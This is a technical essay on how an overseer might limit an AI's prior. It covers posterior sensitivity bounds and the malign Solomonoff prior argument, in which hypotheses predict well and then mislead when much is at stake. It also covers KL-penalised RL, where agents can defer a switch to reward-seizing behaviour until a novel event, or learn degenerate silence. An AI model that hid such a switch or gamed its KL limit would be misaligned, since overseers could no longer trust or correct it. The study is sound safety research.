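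## Whether a prior that starts close stays close after evidence

An overseer can compare priors before the AI has seen any evidence, but the AI acts on its posterior. Suppose a new test of the power-grid change gives a result that is certain if the change leads to disaster and has a 1% probability under either alternative. The probability of disaster then rises from 0.01% to about 1% under the reference prior, and from about 1% to about 50% for AI B.

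| Distance of B from the reference | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| KL(AI from reference) | 0.037 | 1.64 |
| KL(reference from AI) | 0.0096 | 0.65 |
| Smallest contamination ε | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein | 10 | 495 |
| Density ratio | 4.6 | 4.6 |

After the test, all of AI B's distances from the reference have grown at least fortyfold except the density ratio distance, which Bayes' rule preserves. AI A's TV distance stays at about 0.05. A was five times as far from the reference as B before the test, but B is now ten times as far from it as A.

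Statisticians have proved results about such cases that seem to contradict one another because they hold different things fixed. Some limit how far apart two posteriors can move, some show that a tiny change can reverse any conclusion, and some older theorems show that the prior eventually stops mattering.

### How much evidence can magnify a difference

Sprungk proves that if the AI and the reference share the same likelihoods,

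TV between posteriors ≤ (2 / Z) × TV between priors

where Z is the evidence term under either prior. To see why, take any event E. Let S_P(E) be the sum of prior times likelihood over the hypotheses in E under the AI's prior, and S_R(E) the same sum under the reference. The posterior probabilities of E are S_P(E)/Z_P and S_R(E)/Z_R, and their difference splits into two parts:

[S_P(E) − S_R(E)] / Z_R + [S_P(E) / Z_P] × [Z_R − Z_P] / Z_R

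Likelihoods lie between 0 and 1, so S_P(E) and S_R(E) differ by at most the TV between the priors, as do Z_P and Z_R. The factor S_P(E)/Z_P is a probability, so it is at most 1. Each part is therefore at most TV/Z_R, which gives the bound.

In the example, Z is 0.0101 under the reference and the prior TV is 0.01, so the bound is 1.98. TV never exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't constrain B.

In 2025, Cvetković and Lie tightened it to

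TV between posteriors ≤ [TV between priors + ½ |Z_P − Z_R|] / (larger of Z_P and Z_R)

Z is 0.0200 for B, so this gives 0.75. A short argument gives a tighter bound. TV equals the total amount by which one distribution exceeds the other, summed over the hypotheses where it does. Suppose the AI has the larger Z, as B does. Then R(h)/Z_R is at least R(h)/Z_P, so the AI's posterior for a hypothesis exceeds the reference's by at most the likelihood times [P(h) − R(h)]/Z_P. These excesses sum to at most the prior TV divided by Z_P. If the reference has the larger Z, the same argument works with the roles swapped. The posterior TV is therefore at most the prior TV divided by the larger Z, which is 0.50 for B. The true value is 0.495, so B's departure grew almost as much as the bound allows.

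An overseer can use this to choose a limit on the prior TV. A limit of 0.0005 is enough to keep the posterior TV below 0.05 for any evidence with a Z of at least 0.01 under the reference. That limit is strict, and it doesn't cover more surprising evidence.

Cvetković and Lie also prove lower bounds, which Sprungk did not have. For B, theirs shows that the posterior TV must be at least 0.24. When the two priors have the same Z, the result is simpler:

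(smallest likelihood / Z) × prior TV ≤ posterior TV ≤ prior TV / Z

For example, the prior (0.9125, 0.0774, 0.0101) gives an alarm the same probability as the reference does. Its TV from the reference is 0.0225, so after an alarm the TV must lie between 0.016 and 0.16. The actual value is 0.080.

Cvetković and Lie conclude that posteriors in general will become more sensitive as Z shrinks. Their lower bound supports this less strongly than they suggest. Z is an average of likelihoods, so the smallest likelihood can't exceed it, and the multiplier on the left is at most 1. The lower bound can therefore show that the distance grew only when the two Zs differ, meaning that the two priors assign the evidence different probabilities, as B and the reference do.

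Sprungk shows that the KL divergence between the posteriors, in either direction, is at most the sum of the two KL divergences between the priors, divided by the smaller Z. For AI B this bound is 4.6 nats, while the actual divergences are 1.64 and 0.65. For AI C the bound is infinite, because KL(reference from C) is infinite. Cvetković and Lie give a version that needs only one of the two prior divergences to be finite.

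Wasserstein distance needs stronger assumptions. No two hypotheses may be more than some distance D apart, and the likelihood may change by at most K per unit of ground distance. Then

W between posteriors ≤ (1 + DK)² / (smaller Z)² × W between priors

Sprungk also gives a sharper but longer formula. For B it gives a bound of about 1,015, which is uninformative because no two distributions over the power-grid hypotheses can be more than 1,000 apart. The condition on K is also demanding. For a measurement with normal errors of standard deviation σ, K is about 0.61/σ, so a more precise instrument gives a weaker guarantee. If the likelihood is only continuous, Sprungk shows that the posteriors converge as the priors do, but not how quickly.

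### Why more data weakens the guarantee

Z is the average likelihood relative to the best one. As data accumulate, fewer hypotheses fit nearly as well as the best, so Z falls. In the earlier measurement example, the reference prior for θ has variance 2 and each measurement has error variance 1. The figures below assume that the measurements average 1.

| Number of measurements | Z | 1/Z |
|---|---|---|
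| 1 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 182 |

Sprungk cites a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who showed that for very small changes to a continuous prior, the worst possible magnification is exactly the multiplier in the proof, 1/Z.

*Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference* (Gustafson and Wasserman, 1995) defines sensitivity as the distance between posteriors divided by the distance between priors, for a vanishingly small change in the prior. It shows that with n data points and k unknown quantities, the worst-case sensitivity grows like n^(k/2). The likelihood narrows in proportion to 1/√n in each of k directions, so the share of the prior that fits the data well shrinks like 1/n^(k/2). With ten unknowns, a hundred times as much data multiplies the worst-case sensitivity by about 10^10.

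They call this counterintuitive. Ruling out an obvious possible cause, a prior with a spike exactly at the value the data will favor, doesn't prevent it. Gustafson and Wasserman get the same growth rate by multiplying the reference's density by a modest constant within a small ball around the best-fitting value and then rescaling. The resulting priors are close to the reference even in density ratio distance.

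Bayes' rule preserves the density ratio distance, but the total variation distance (TV) can still grow by a large factor if it starts very small. Suppose the AI doubles the reference's density on an interval that holds 0.1% of the prior probability. The density ratio distance is ln 2 and the TV is about 0.001. If the data raise the interval's probability under the reference to 41%, the TV grows about 170 times to 0.17, which is the most that a density ratio distance of ln 2 allows. Finer intervals make the starting TV smaller and the magnification larger without raising this maximum. An overseer who cares about the final disagreement rather than its growth can therefore worry less about this magnification if the density ratio distance is bounded.

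Sensitivity can shrink as data accumulate if the prior must keep a particular shape. Gustafson and Wasserman start with a normal prior, move it towards any other normal prior, and measure the change with KL or a related divergence. With normal data, the worst-case sensitivity shrinks at the rate 1/n. For a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and measurements averaging 0, it falls from 0.17 after five measurements to 0.01 after a hundred. If the measurements average 4, which conflicts with the prior, it falls from 3.8 to 0.31. The type of change matters as well as the class of priors, because mixing a small amount of a very narrow normal distribution into the prior brings back the original growth.

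The method can also show which part of a prior matters. In an example with two unknowns whose prior correlation is one half, a change to the prior on one unknown affected that unknown's posterior about four times as much as the other's. Gustafson (1996), in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, found that as the number of unknowns increases, the class of permitted changes must narrow for sensitivity to stay reasonable with large samples.

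Gustafson and Wasserman warn that a class of priors can also be so small that it understates the sensitivity. A trained system may not have a bell-curve prior, so an overseer can rely on the reassuring results only after enforcing or checking that shape.

### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) conclude in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that Bayesian inference can be brittle, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can move the posterior estimate anywhere in its possible range.

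Their first theorem concerns a model in which each value of a parameter θ implies a distribution for the data. The prior over θ stays fixed, but an adversary who knows the data may replace each data distribution with another within a distance α of it, measured by TV or by a related metric that also tolerates small shifts in location. The theorem is that for any α, however small, if the instruments record the data finely enough, the adversary can push the posterior estimate of any chosen quantity as low or as high as the original model allows. This holds for any number of data points, whatever their values.

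In their example, someone wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and has one data point, at ½. In the original model, a high θ puts most of the probability near 1 and a low θ puts most of it near 0. The prior over θ is uniform, so the estimate is ½ both before and after the observation. The adversary then cuts a very narrow gap around ½ in every distribution with θ below 0.999, reducing the density there to a billionth of its former value, and leaves the other distributions unchanged. Each distribution has changed by no more than roughly the width of the gap, and the estimate before the observation is still about ½. But a data point at ½ is now far more likely when θ is above 0.999 than when it is below, so the posterior estimate jumps to nearly 1. Cutting the gap in a different set of distributions would send it to nearly 0.

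The trick works only if α is large enough to remove nearly all the probability of what the instrument recorded. Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the always-heads coin is 0.91. If the "fair" coins really land heads only 49% of the time, that probability rises only to 0.93. Inference from the power-grid alarm is also robust, because the alarm either goes off or doesn't. Inference from a voltage reading to ten decimal places would not be, since any exact reading has a tiny probability under every hypothesis.

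The second theorem is closer to the overseer's problem, because the likelihoods stay the same and only the prior varies. The hypotheses are now all possible data distributions. The analyst specifies finitely many features of the prior, such as how the mean, the variance and a few higher moments are distributed, and any prior with those features is allowed. Under weak conditions, the posterior estimates from these priors again cover the whole possible range, no matter how many features the analyst specifies.

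For one data point on the interval from 0 to 1 and a uniform prior on the first k moments, Owhadi and colleagues give a formula. The estimate of the mean starts at ½ for every allowed prior, and after the observation the highest estimate is at least

1 − 4e (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

where δ is the precision of the measurement and e is about 2.718. If k is 1 and δ is one millionth, the highest estimate is at least 0.90. With k = 2, the formula guarantees the same figure only if δ is about 4 × 10^−11. Each extra moment therefore greatly increases the precision at which the formula guarantees brittleness, though it never removes the problem. An overseer who approves a prior by checking a list of summary statistics has fixed only finitely many features, so the theorem is a strong argument against relying on such a list.

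### Are the worst priors a fair test?

One objection is that the adversary picks the worst prior after seeing the data. Nobody would put a gap at ½ without knowing that the data point would land there. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior always depends on the data in this kind of analysis, so the objection would rule out all of robust Bayesian statistics.

That answer is fair to give other statisticians, but it doesn't settle the matter for an AI, whose prior exists before the data arrive. An accidental flaw in the prior would rarely be in exactly the wrong place, but someone who could predict or control what the AI will see could put one there on purpose. An overseer who sets a limit has to allow for that.

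Another objection is that the worst priors look absurd, because they make the observed data almost impossible under most hypotheses. Owhadi and colleagues respond by forbidding this. They require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some baseline (this α is unrelated to the earlier one). Their example asks how much probability an unknown distribution puts above ¾, when all that the allowed priors share is an expected mean of 3/8. Before the data, the highest estimate is ½. Afterwards, with very precise data, it is

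1 / (1 + 1/α²)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. One hypothesis can fit the data up to α² times better than another, so the odds can change by up to that factor. If α is 1, every hypothesis explains the data equally well, so the estimate stays at ½ and the data are uninformative. With α = 2 the highest estimate is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. If the limit applies to each data point separately, a tolerance of 10% is enough to reach 0.99 after 25 points. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness trade off against each other. The power-grid test had a factor of a hundred, which makes it informative but also magnifies B's departure.

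Sprungk replies that brittleness and his stability bounds concern different neighbourhoods. In the first theorem, two models are close if, for each hypothesis, their data distributions are close on average over all the data that might have appeared. Such models can still disagree completely about the observed data. Sprungk fixes the observed data and averages over hypotheses, which limits how much Z can change. The second theorem covers all priors that share a few features, a much larger set than a small ball around a reference.

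In the gap example, whether a limit on the prior catches the adversary's change can depend on the distance used. If each data distribution counts as a separate hypothesis, the adversary has moved 99.9% of the prior probability to hypotheses that had zero probability under the original prior. The TV between the two priors is therefore 0.999, and any sensible TV limit would reject the change. A Wasserstein limit might allow it, because each piece of probability has moved only a tiny distance if the ground metric is the TV between the hypotheses' predictions. Sprungk's Wasserstein bound gives no protection, because the likelihood collapses over that tiny distance and K is enormous.

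### Averaging over the data

Owhadi and colleagues accept that robustness can also be defined without taking the worst case for one fixed set of data. One alternative is to draw the data at random from a fixed true distribution and ask whether two close priors will very probably lead to close posteriors once there are enough data. This is a version of what statisticians call qualitative robustness, and it prevents an adversary from choosing the prior after seeing the data.

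Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, show that a small TV distance between priors still doesn't guarantee close posteriors. They build on Lorraine Schwartz's theorem that, under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true value if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. A neighbourhood here is the set of all values whose predictions are within some KL divergence of the true value's predictions. The probability of a neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so a tiny change to the prior can reduce it to zero.

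For example, the reference prior with variance 2 gives a probability of about one in ten billion that θ lies between 9 and 11. If an AI's prior moves this probability elsewhere, its TV distance from the reference is that same amount. If θ is 10, the reference's posterior will concentrate around 10, but the AI's will stay at least 1 away from it however much evidence arrives.

Giving positive probability to every region doesn't solve the problem. If the parameter can take any value on an infinite line, every prior gives some regions arbitrarily little probability. On a bounded space, Owhadi and Scovel show that robustness requires a TV limit smaller than one divided by the number of small balls needed to cover the space. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, robustness to within 0.05 requires a TV limit below 0.2. With ten such parameters, and distance defined as the largest difference in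 any one of them, the limit has to be below about one in ten million. Owhadi and Scovel suggest that the most robust prior spreads its probability as evenly as possible over the space.

KL does better at keeping posteriors close. Owhadi and Scovel report that small KL changes to the prior keep the distribution of posteriors close in the limit of large data, even though the sensitivity for fixed data may grow without bound. If KL(reference from AI) is finite, the AI can't rule out anything the reference allows, the way AI C rules out disaster. A finite KL(AI from reference) doesn't guarantee this, but a contamination limit below 1 does.

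### When priors wash out

Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a narrow bell curve around the true value as data accumulate, for any prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that value. The theorem also requires a finite number of parameters, a model that contains the true data distribution, and some smoothness conditions. Owhadi and colleagues note that with infinitely many parameters, whether the result still holds depends on subtle details of the set-up.

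David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about predictions in 1962. Suppose the reference is right about how the data arise, and the AI gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the reference, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence of observations. Then the AI's predictions will almost surely merge with the reference's as observations accumulate.

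Sprungk explains why none of this contradicts the growth in sensitivity. The wash-out theorems concern two fixed priors as the data increase, whereas the sensitivity results concern the worst nearby prior for a fixed amount of data. For a continuous quantity, there is always a prior within any given TV distance that gives zero probability to a small region around the truth, and so fails the condition that the wash-out theorems require.

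The power-grid example shows both effects. Suppose the change does lead to disaster and the AI runs the original simulation repeatedly, setting off the alarm every time.

| Alarms in a row | Disaster, reference | Disaster, AI B | TV, B from reference | TV, C from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.068 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.016 |
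| 7 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.9997 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

B's distance from the reference rises to 0.81, then falls almost to zero. The effect of B's prior fades, but only after a period in which B and the reference would probably make opposite decisions. C starts a hundred times closer to the reference than B does but ends at the maximum possible distance.

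Such episodes are rare if the reference is right, since the probability of seven alarms in a row is then about 0.0009. When evidence is weighted by its probability under the reference, the average TV between posteriors is at most the TV between the priors plus the TV between their predictions of that evidence. The predictions can't differ by more than the priors do, so the average is at most twice the prior TV. For B that is 0.02 for any experiment, and the probability under the reference of a posterior TV of 0.5 or more is at most 4%. This will reassure an overseer whose AI makes many routine decisions, but it is much less useful to one who is mainly worried about disaster, because the average gives the cases where disaster is true a weight of only one in ten thousand.

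## Unlikely hypotheses that gain weight later

In the last example, repeated alarms eventually led both AI B and the reference to the truth, but evidence can also lead an AI away from the truth. A hypothesis might start with a tiny probability, gain weight by predicting routine events well for months, then make a false prediction when a great deal depends on it.

### A year of good forecasts

Suppose a fourth AI, AI X, has the reference prior plus one extra hypothesis with a probability of one in a million. Every day it forecasts whether the power grid will need its reserve generators. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the reference prior always assigns a probability of 0.90 to the actual outcome, and the extra hypothesis always assigns 0.95.

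Each day multiplies the odds of the extra hypothesis by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The odds are even after 256 days and 165 to 1 in its favour after 350 days. Engineers then propose a change to the controls that will lead to disaster. Under the reference, the probability of disaster is 0.5 and the change is otherwise safe. Under the extra hypothesis, the probability of disaster is zero. AI X therefore assigns disaster a probability of 0.003 and calculates an expected damage of 3 units, compared with 500 under the reference. If its rule is to approve any change with an expected damage below 5, it approves this one.

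| Log loss in nats | Reference | AI X |
|---|---|---|
| 350 routine forecasts | 36.88 | 31.76 |
| The change to the controls | 0.69 | 5.81 |
| Total | 37.57 | 37.57 |

The two totals differ by a millionth of a nat, yet AI X has approved a disaster that the reference would have prevented.

The contamination guarantee allows this. It caps an AI's extra total log loss at ln[1/(1 − ε)], which is about 0.011 nats for AI B and a millionth of a nat for AI X. Sterkenburg proves the general version in *Solomonoff induction*, where the extra loss relative to any component is at most −ln w, and w is that component's starting weight.

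The guarantee limits only the total. Let G be the number of times more probable the contaminant made the data so far than the reference did. Then

AI's lead over the reference = ln[(1 − ε) + εG]

largest extra loss on the next forecast = lead + ln[1/(1 − ε)]

The AI can therefore lose on one important forecast everything it gained on the routine ones, and log loss ignores the difference in stakes.

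After the disaster, the extra hypothesis has a probability of zero, and AI X's beliefs match the reference's again. If people can check every important forecast and recover from a mistake, the harm is limited to one mistake. But if nobody can ever check the forecast, the hypothesis keeps its weight and can mislead the AI again.

The extra hypothesis gained weight only because it predicted better than the reference. If the reference is right about how the data arise, a large gain is very unlikely. The chance of getting data that the extra hypothesis makes at least a million times more probable than the reference does is at most one in a million, because the extra hypothesis's total probability for such data can't exceed 1. The danger therefore comes almost entirely from references that predict worse than they could, as any practical one will. This supports Christiano's preferred remedy of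 improving the outer prior.

### Why a hypothesis might mislead on purpose

Christiano worries that a universal prior contains hypotheses that, unlike ordinary ones, tend to fail at the worst moment. The best-known universal prior is Solomonoff's, which covers every computer program that prints a sequence of symbols. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

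Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument. The weights depend on a program's length but not its running time, so the shortest program that makes a given prediction may be a strange one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write most programs would be to call ordinary Python and give it the normal code. If the modified version had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacked, nearly every short program would bypass it.

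Simulating a universe could be a similar shortcut, because simple laws and a simple starting state can take very few bits to write down. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the game, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and a rule for reading off the output. Picking out one important decision that somebody makes using the Solomonoff prior would take at least a million bytes, so including the agents adds few bytes by comparison.

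Those agents could work out that their behaviour affects the prior. They might then predict accurately wherever somebody uses the prior, to influence a decision later. They also have an advantage over other programs, because they can ignore most of the places where a prediction might be needed. Xu guesses that they would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand within those. On these guesses, the agents' weight would be a billion to a trillion times higher in the decisions they care about. That would raise a one-in-a-trillion hypothesis to between 0.1% and even odds.

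Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then switches to misleading need not be longer, and so have less weight, than one that never switches, because nobody has to write the switch into it. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the agents in that universe arrive at the strategy by themselves. He grants that agents with different aims might cancel each other out, but one simple universe could have most of the influence over a given decision, or a hundred rival groups could each act with a 1% chance and otherwise not interfere.

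### Is the argument sound?

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says he used to reject the argument because if sound reasoning gives some weight to being in a simulation, people should too, and no attack has taken place. Conversations with Sam Eisenstat, Vanessa Kosoy and other researchers partly changed his mind. People know that whatever makes a prediction is itself part of the world, but the Solomonoff prior doesn't include that knowledge. Under the prior, the data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision maker's sensors. Simulators would target only decision makers, so their hypothesis already implies most of that information.

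Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and supply a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight as important moments pass without any interference, though perhaps slowly. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter defended a computable version of Solomonoff's method, limited to programs below a certain length and running time, because it has a similar bound on total prediction error. Another replied that a program with its own goals can stay well within such a bound and choose when to make its wrong predictions. AI X shows that the bound does allow this, but this doesn't establish that such programs would gain much weight.

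Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks Solomonoff's prior is a distraction. He imagines an honest, superintelligent AI that advises humanity on whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. People ask which choice their president is more likely to approve of in ten years. The AI reasons that such moments are easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators will reward whichever answer they prefer. It therefore recommends giving in, even though war would turn out better in the real world.

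Matolcsi attributes part of the problem to people asking for a probability when they should have asked for an expected value. Suppose the AI gives a 99% probability to being in a simulation where one unit of value is at stake, and 1% to being in the real world where a thousand units are. Its forecast of what the president will say depends almost entirely on the simulation, but a decision weighted by the stakes gives the real world about ten times as much influence as the simulation. The same gap between accuracy and harm let AI X approve the disaster.

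If Matolcsi is right, replacing Solomonoff's prior with another wouldn't be enough, because the problem could affect any capable system that tests hypotheses only against its own inputs and can reason about who might be producing them. But Matolcsi accepts that this probably won't matter in the real world for some time, and that there are more ordinary reasons to distrust such an adviser.

### Learners with limited computing power

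In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the situation the argument describes is possible. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so on this view agents inside a computable program can't simulate anyone who uses it, although they can influence the prior itself. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence that substitute, because it would favour fast programs and a program that has to simulate a universe before it produces a prediction is extremely slow.

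One commenter on the post replies that agents needn't run an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will decide whom to trust, and act accordingly, without building a copy of the government. The commenter concedes that a learner that used its computing power as well as possible would be immune, because nothing inside it could predict better with the same computing power. Real learners fall short of that, so a more efficient reasoner could still emerge inside one. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* adds that sufficiently large neural networks, if they can simulate something like the Game of Life, would share the weakness that Christiano found in Solomonoff's method.

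None of these writers reports an experiment. The simulated universes seem the least likely part of the story for any existing system, but the accounting doesn't depend on them. A habit acquired in training could also improve routine predictions and fail badly in a rare situation, without any agent planning it. Applying the accounting to such a habit is an inference, because a trained network has no explicit weights on hypotheses.

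### What a universal prior guarantees

An overseer might still want to approve a universal prior as the reference because of its theoretical guarantees, which Sterkenburg examines. The prior is a mixture of all the computable ways of generating data. If one of them is the true source, the mixture's predictions will converge to the right probabilities. Its total log loss will also exceed that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be large. For a predictor with a weight of 2^−1000, it is 693 nats, which is enough for about 150 occasions when the mixture gives a 1% chance to an outcome that the predictor was correctly sure of. The guarantee doesn't restrict when those occasions arise or what depends on them.

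No computer can run the mixture either, and any approximation that a computer can run lacks the universal guarantee of Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always adding a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least 0.69 nats at every step. But a computer can generate the sequence, so some other program predicts it perfectly.

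Sterkenburg is also sceptical that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity. The guarantee holds because every computable source has some weight, and the proof doesn't need short programs to have more. Which programs count as short depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor. So an overseer who approves "the Solomonoff prior" hasn't yet approved a definite set of probabilities. The choice of language also matters to Christiano's argument, because Xu expects the agents to concentrate on users whose language makes the agents' own universe short to describe. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every real learner makes restrictive assumptions, and working out when they are appropriate.

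### What each distance would detect

If the reference gives AI X's extra hypothesis zero probability, both KL(AI from reference) and the density ratio distance are infinite, so AI X exceeds any finite limit on either measure. A broad reference will often give such a hypothesis a tiny probability instead. The table assumes one in a trillion, so AI X gives the hypothesis a million times the reference's probability.

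| Measure | AI X's distance from the reference |
|---|---|
| TV | 0.000001 |
| Smallest contamination ε | 0.000001 |
| KL(AI from reference) | 0.000013 |
| KL(reference from AI) | 0.000001 |
| Wasserstein, by predicted damage | 0.0000002 |
| Density ratio | 13.8 |

TV and contamination are insensitive to small weights by design. KL(AI from reference) includes the millionfold increase, but only as a logarithm multiplied by one in a million, so the contribution is tiny. A KL limit strict enough to reject AI X would therefore also reject almost any other departure from the reference.

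Wasserstein distance depends on how far the ground metric places the extra hypothesis from the others. The hypothesis predicts no damage, so a metric based on predicted damage puts it beside "safe". The overseer could instead place it according to the damage it might cause by misleading the AI. But even at 1,000 units away, it would add only 0.001 to the Wasserstein distance. It would have to be a million units away to push the total past a limit of 1, so the overseer would already need to have identified the hypothesis and judged it catastrophic.

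Only the density ratio distance, at 13.8 nats, clearly flags AI X. The extra hypothesis gains about 0.054 nats on the reference's other hypotheses each day, so this distance amounts to a head start of 256 days. AI X reaches even odds on day 256, and the reference would reach them on about day 511. A density ratio limit of ln 2 would cut the head start to 13 days, but it would also reject equally large changes to harmless hypotheses.

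Even a strict limit only stops the AI from being misled much sooner than an AI using the reference prior would be. If the reference prior itself gives the extra hypothesis a probability of one in a million, an AI that matches it exactly has a distance of zero on every measure but still approves the same disastrous change on the same day.

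## What KL limits have done in language model training

Developers often fine-tune language models under a KL penalty, which is the nearest thing to a field test of limiting an AI's distance from a reference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts with a base model that has learned to predict text. A second model, the reward model, learns from people's preferences to score answers. The developer then adjusts the base model to maximize

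average reward − β × KL(trained model from base model)

where β is the price of each nat.

The penalty constrains a model's text rather than its beliefs about the world, so its wording could stay close to the base model's while its beliefs changed, or the reverse. The mathematics still applies to priors, because a neighbourhood works the same way whatever its distributions describe. The ideal trained model has the same form as the tilted prior used to find the worst case, with reward in place of loss and 1/β in place of λ. The experiments also show what an optimizer finds when it searches a neighbourhood for high reward. The claim that training would similarly push an AI's prior towards the edge of its neighbourhood is only an inference.

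### Closeness to an imitator

A base model only approximates the people whose text it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that an AI can stay close to this approximation without staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but a model imitating that person presses it 1% of the time because its training data doesn't rule this out. If the trained AI also presses it 1% of the time, it matches the imitator but does something the person never does.

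The AI's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But the AI's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the AI sometimes does things the person never does.

Training an imitator to predict a person usually makes only KL(person from imitator) small, and that can be small even if the imitator gives a little probability to things the person would never do. Unlike KL, TV distances add up safely, so if an AI is within 0.01 of an imitator and the imitator is within 0.01 of a person, the AI is within 0.02 of the person. By inference, an overseer has the same problem with KL if the reference prior is an estimate, such as one a model learned from experts' forecasts.

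### Why new situations are cheap

The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator with Solomonoff's prior over programs that might describe the person's behaviour. For each program, the prior also includes a version that behaves identically until something happens that has never happened before, then switches to a policy with near-maximum reward.

If the switch takes 100 extra bits to describe, including the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, the switching version starts with at least 2^−100 of the original's weight. Both versions make the same predictions until the event happens, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. When the event happens, the near-optimal policy still has at least 2^−100 of the imitator's total weight. An agent that follows this policy has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, however long it continues. Over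 a million words, that is less than 0.0001 nats per word.

As in the malign prior argument, the data so far can't count against the unwanted hypothesis. Here the agent in training has a reason to seek out that hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't need goals of its own.

More training data helps very little. With more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching the billionth time step is a new event with a very short description. An agent could imitate the base model until then and save its KL budget for afterwards.

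The theorem is alarming only if near-maximum reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from earlier work, which argues that a capable agent could best secure its reward by seizing control of how people provide it. No computer can run the ideal imitator, but Cohen and colleagues think increasingly careful and open-minded learners might share its weakness.

They also prove that a TV limit does worse, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly. Under a TV limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for reward. If it raised the probability of any other action, moving the increase to an optimal action would earn more reward without increasing the TV distance.

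For example, suppose a trusted adviser answers honestly 90% of the time, flatters 10% of the time and never invents evidence. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, flattery earns 2 and invented evidence earns 10. With a TV limit of 0.05, the policy with the highest average reward invents evidence 5% of the time. A KL limit of 0.005 nats, which also guarantees a TV of at most 0.05, forbids inventing evidence and lets flattery rise only to about 13%.

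This is a strong argument for KL(AI from reference) over TV when the reference gives bad actions zero probability, but an imitator that allows for a wide range of behavior seldom does. With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty anything the base model does once in 22,000 tries.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy played the teacher. The agent earned a reward for each student reply, based on how positive a small sentiment model rated it. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The researchers capped the agent's total KL at 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead of penalizing each nat.

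The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its allowed KL divergence early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it could not make this switch within the limit and kept up the silence less reliably.

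GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model over the 10-nat agents in about 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agents in about 89%. The experiment had only seven training runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because that agent had not learned to earn enough reward. The exact percentages deserve little weight with so few runs and an old automated judge, but the silence is clearly visible in the transcripts.

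The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agents are more than 10 nats from the people behind the training data, although within 10 nats of the model that imitates those people. However, silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking policies are simple.

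Doubling the conversation's length under the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average per token can therefore hide a large departure, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar effect in another kind of training, which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Because the KL penalty adds up over tokens, changing only the few tokens of the final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a whole chain of reasoning, and it gets the same reward.

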